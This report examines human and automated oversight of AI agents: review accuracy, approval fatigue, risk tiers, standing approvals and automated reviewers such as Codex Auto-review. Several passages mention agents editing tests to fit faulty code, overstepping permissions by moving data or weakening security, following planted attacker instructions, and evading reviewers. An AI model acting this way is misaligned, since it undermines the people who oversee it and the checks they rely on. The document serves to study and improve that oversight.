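*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

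The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), such as approving or rejecting something. The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. So a finance manager who knows the suppliers may improve on an agent's payments, while someone who can't follow the refund code may make things worse by overruling the agent.

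These figures measure average performance, so they don't show whether reviewers prevent very expensive mistakes. A company may accept a few more wrongly rejected payments to prevent one such mistake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

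This time, people's gains from working with AI were larger when the AI explained itself. The explanations may not have helped them recognise wrong answers, because if an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will raise their average score. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments with explanations or divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

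### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these measures to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

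In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and replace it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. Across the three forcing methods, people followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so wrong advice still did considerable harm. Over all questions, the forcing methods didn't improve accuracy (57% against 56%). The three methods didn't differ significantly,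 so the benefit can't be attributed to deciding first in particular.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate effect of deciding before seeing the AI's answer. 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from when they saw the AI's answer immediately.

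People kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong one 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted it. Compared with when they made a mistake, they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they correctly changed their minds.

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can also miss its errors. In 26% of the cases the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, people were less accurate when they decided first than when they saw its answer immediately.

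Some reviewers should answer "I can't tell" instead of yes or no, so an approval screen should offer that option, though reviewers may need encouragement to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly restored that willingness.

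### Checklists and independent tests

Many programmers in the coding experiment never examined the risk that mattered, so telling reviewers what to look for should help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years' professional experience as developers. All reviewed code that contained security faults and were to assume that it passed its tests. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the faults as those who were not.

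Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve results further, even when the researchers shortened it to fit the code and its faults. Braz and colleagues report that earlier studies of checklists had conflicting results. The experiment covered security faults, so it doesn't show whether the instruction distracted reviewers from other problems. A company would also need to know which risks to name. Telling reviewers to "check refunds as well as charges" would help with the faulty billing code, but only if someone had already thought of refunds.

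A test can preserve that knowledge if its author works from the requirements instead of the agent's code. If an agent gets refunds wrong, it may make the same mistake in its code and its tests, and the code will then pass. A refund test written from the requirements would expose the mistake.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much a check can depend on such knowledge, though its reviewers were AI models. Without a specification, a model found every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step early. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five reviews of a function for calculating rates, the model raised a concern about sorting but missed the error in the formula and declared the code correct.

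*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the tests before the product code found more defects in the tests, but the same share of defects in the product code. Showing reviewers the tests doesn't replace running independent ones, but reading them first could reveal that an agent has edited a test to fit its own faulty code.

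### A second person who judges independently

A second reviewer may be more useful if neither person sees the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which one person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues calculated how this approach would have worked in ten existing datasets, including medical images, fake videos and news headlines. It would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. The second person would have had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

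The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the new method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

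That is a drawback for a review gate meant to catch an agent's mistakes. The first person can also make the same mistake as the AI, and then the second never sees the case. The method suits questions with a few possible answers, such as whether the company owes the amount on an invoice. For a long code change, an independent judgment could mean writing the code again.

### Speed, accuracy or confidence

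The experiments used different tasks, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable, but they differ in what they improved.

| Remedy | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements linked to the agent's log | Speed in recognising errors | The number of errors recognised; confidence in missed errors rose |
| Delaying the AI's answer or asking people to decide first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
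| Showing the AI's answer only if it disagrees (Kokje and colleagues) | Accuracy when the AI was right | Overall accuracy; accuracy fell when the AI was wrong |
| Asking reviewers to focus on security | Detection of security faults | A checklist added no significant gain |
| Reading tests first | Detection of faults in the tests | Detection of faults in the product code |
| Independent judgments with a second person | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |

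None of these remedies clearly made confidence a better guide to whether an approval was right. Kokje and colleagues came closest, but they asked about confidence only after a disagreement, so their result does not cover mistakes that the person and the AI shared.

For the refund report, a linked display would take the checker to the card records faster. To find the missing €15,000, they would also need a reason to look at the bank transfers. The company could ask them to check every way it pays refunds, or have them add up the refunds from its bank and card statements before they see the agent's figure.

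## Approval fatigue, risk tiers and automated reviewers

Careful review is slow. Even with the most accurate of the three displays, people needed almost nine minutes per task. Agents increase the number of items that need such a review, and the number of reviewers usually grows more slowly. The time available for each item is:

time per item = reviewers × review time each ÷ items

Suppose four programmers at the web shop each spend five hours a week on reviews, and 60 pull requests arrive each week. They can spend 20 minutes on each pull request. If agents double the number of pull requests to 120, the time for each falls to 10 minutes. To keep reviews at 20 minutes, the shop would need eight reviewers, or its four reviewers would each have to spend ten hours a week.

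### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

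Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. At those rates, the web shop's 20 minutes would shrink to less than 10. The pull requests also got longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, so the time per line would fall from 34 seconds to about 10. That assumes reviewers work the same hours and read everything. At this company, people stopped reviewing many of the changes:

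| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve without comment, so these figures don't show how many reviewers had stopped reading.

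Reviewers at one company didn't review AI-written pull requests less closely than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review. The labelled pull requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

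This company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so other companies may see less change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

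### What an unchanged revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Reverts should have become more common if thinner review had let many more serious faults through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

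It is much weaker evidence that reviewers still catch what they used to. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. If commit B refunds €40 instead of €36, few customers will complain, and the shop may not notice until it closes its accounts. A programmer would then probably correct the calculation in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix rather than a revert. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to find.

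The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests does not. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the company's data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

### The work of checking

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang (2026) studied the burden of checking AI output. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks. The study compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions while typing, a chat window or a structured request form.

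With AI, participants reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code, but they had to check and repair the model's output. A measure of "verification load" combined five signs of this work: failed runs, the time before the code first ran, rewriting, pauses, and switching between windows or activities. Stress and fatigue rose over the session, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. Checking may not have caused the fatigue, since tired people also pause more and make more mistakes. The experiment covered little more than a single session, so it didn't measure the effects of months of such work.

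*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance raised developers' workload when they had to understand existing code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. The paper attributes this to developers having to follow the code while also comparing the AI's account with their own understanding. Their workload stayed high after they lost access to the AI, perhaps because it had done some of the reasoning they needed to understand the code. The finding may apply to reviewing pull requests, which is closer to understanding existing code than to writing new code.

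### How experienced developers save time

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, for which they used four shortcuts. The last column of the table shows how a reviewer using each shortcut could miss a fault like the one in the billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds.

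| Shortcut | Reason for using it | How it could miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that the agent followed its plan | Checking every step is too slow | The plan includes refunds, but the code doesn't |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Results are quicker to read than code | No test includes a refund |
| Skim the code or the agent's summary | There is too much to read | The summary says that the code adds up all charges |
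| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer can't judge the details | The reviewer doesn't know how the system records refunds |

One developer released a feature written in Go a month after first learning the language. The developer had reviewed every line and said that "they looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

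Developers also found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and they had to reread the code each time the agent corrected it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews show how these developers described their work, but they don't measure how many faults the developers missed.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a shortage of time is only part of the problem. A person who oversees an agent needs to pay attention, know the subject and keep track of what the agent is doing. The agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can absorb them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People then stop looking closely at what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

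The person also does less of the work and so loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failure as it does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues sum up the argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer." If developers train agents on people's approvals, hasty approvals will reward the agents for work that is easy to approve.

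The studies above support the claim about overload. At the company where output doubled, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, and Fan's participants grew more tired over a session. The studies don't show a lasting loss of skill. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure skill, and Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer only once. Mitchell and colleagues cite those interviews in support, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. A convincing test would measure the same reviewers' skill before and after months of working with agents. The studies also don't test whether hasty approvals make later agents worse.

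Another, simpler explanation for the shortcuts is that developers lack time. Some of the interviewed developers let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on. Developers who adjust their review this way still have the skill and are choosing where to use it. If time is the main problem, a lighter workload would help immediately, whereas lost skill would take practice to recover.

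Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, and reply that agents are changing too fast for that. People also need to find out when they were wrong in order to adapt. The programmers in the coding experiment found out after their first round, but reviewers at work seldom do.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known faults among the candidates, which would give reviewers that feedback. It would also measure the share of faults that reviewers miss, which the revert rate can't measure. The software would have to block a planted fault even if the reviewer approved it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff. They also suggest breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI.

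### How often people approve permission prompts

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97 of every 100 were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users do reject other things, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

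Anthropic tested how closely people review approval prompts by replacing one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though some of that decline could reflect differences between people who had answered many prompts and those who had answered few. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative that it sells.

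Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised by CFA UK, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

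*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. Actions had run on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

### Sorting actions by risk and reversibility

One remedy is to ask people only about actions that could do serious or lasting harm. Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files in the project's folder, because a programmer can review and undo those edits later. An automated reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands and connections to outside services.

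The web shop could use similar tiers:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the refund code | Nothing changes | Software allows it |
| Edit the code on a branch | Git can restore the old version | Software allows it; a person reviews the commit before the merge |
| Install a package from the internet | It could run harmful code | An automated reviewer, then a person if in doubt |
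| Merge the refund change | The shop can restore the code but not the money it has overpaid | A person |
| Pay the printing firm €4,800 | The money may be gone | A person |

The risk tier has to depend on what the action affects. An edit to the refund code is easy to undo while it is on a branch, but after the merge it changes what customers receive. The software should work out the tier from the action itself. Kodathala and colleagues warn against skipping an approval based on the agent's account of where a request came from.

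Suppose the finance manager has an hour a day for 60 requests, or one minute each. If software handles the 50 least risky ones, the manager can spend six minutes on each of the other ten. That helps only if the software chooses well. If it classifies payments to known suppliers as low-risk, the printing firm's duplicate invoice will be among the 50 the manager never sees. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who became more likely to approve carelessly with each prompt, and likewise found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. They assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it.

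Another way to reduce approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do only limited damage. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing works only if somebody has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

### The danger of standing approvals

A standing approval lets an agent take future actions of the same kind without asking again. This removes the binding between an approval and a candidate, because the person approves actions that don't exist yet. Wang and colleagues found that an "always allow" button was the most common remedy for approval fatigue in agent products. They also judged it the least secure over time, since every click adds to what the agent can do without asking.

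The rules people write are often broader than they appear. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such rules.

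Repeatedly approving an action doesn't show that the user wants a standing rule to allow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that grants a permanent permission after, say, ten quick approvals could therefore be relying on decisions the user made while tired or rushed.

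A standing approval is safer with narrow limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested permission prompts that offered "always allow" only within a set boundary. Of the 16 participants, 13 had said they normally used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Participants chose the bounded "always allow" 3.5 times as often as the ordinary one, but each choice covered much less, so the design suits people who would click "always allow" anyway.

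For the printing firm, the manager might approve invoices of up to €500 to one account until the end of the year. The rule also needs a limit on the monthly total. Without one, an agent could split €4,800 into ten payments of €480, each within the €500 limit.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI added an automated reviewer, Auto-review, to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Codex normally runs in a sandbox and must ask before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy, the environment the action would run in and the harm the action could do. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to proceed.

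Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of the seven refused cases and asked the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a person.

In tests with invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as transferring data without permission or weakening security. In the main tests of instructions planted by an attacker, it refused 99.3% of harmful actions. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. But people approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is little evidence of safety. These results are for the April version, which OpenAI has since updated.

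Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. It also never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's automated reviewer has similar limits. In earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says the reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences, and the August announcement still recommends that people check risky changes to live systems themselves.

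So people still have to set the policy, answer the requests that the reviewer passes to them and decide whether the finished work is right. Auto-review allows some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them, so the user must also ask for the right thing. It checks whether an action is safe to run, not whether customers should get €36 or €40. The faulty refund code is safe to run in a sandbox, so somebody still has to find the fault before the merge.

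### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, so whether this requirement covers an agent depends on how the agent is used. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14 as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and intervene. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and stay alert to automation bias and overreliance. Dhanorkar and colleagues point to paragraph 4(a), which concerns understanding the system's limitations and detecting anomalies.

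An "approve or reject" button lets the overseer refuse an output, but it covers little else on this list. A developer who doesn't know Go can reject an agent's Go code but may be unable to interpret it. Knowing about automation bias isn't enough either, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically scored lower when errors were planted in it.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. A company can at least work out whether its reviewers have the time. If checking a payment properly takes six minutes, a finance manager with an hour a day can check ten, and any others should wait until the next day or go to another reviewer.
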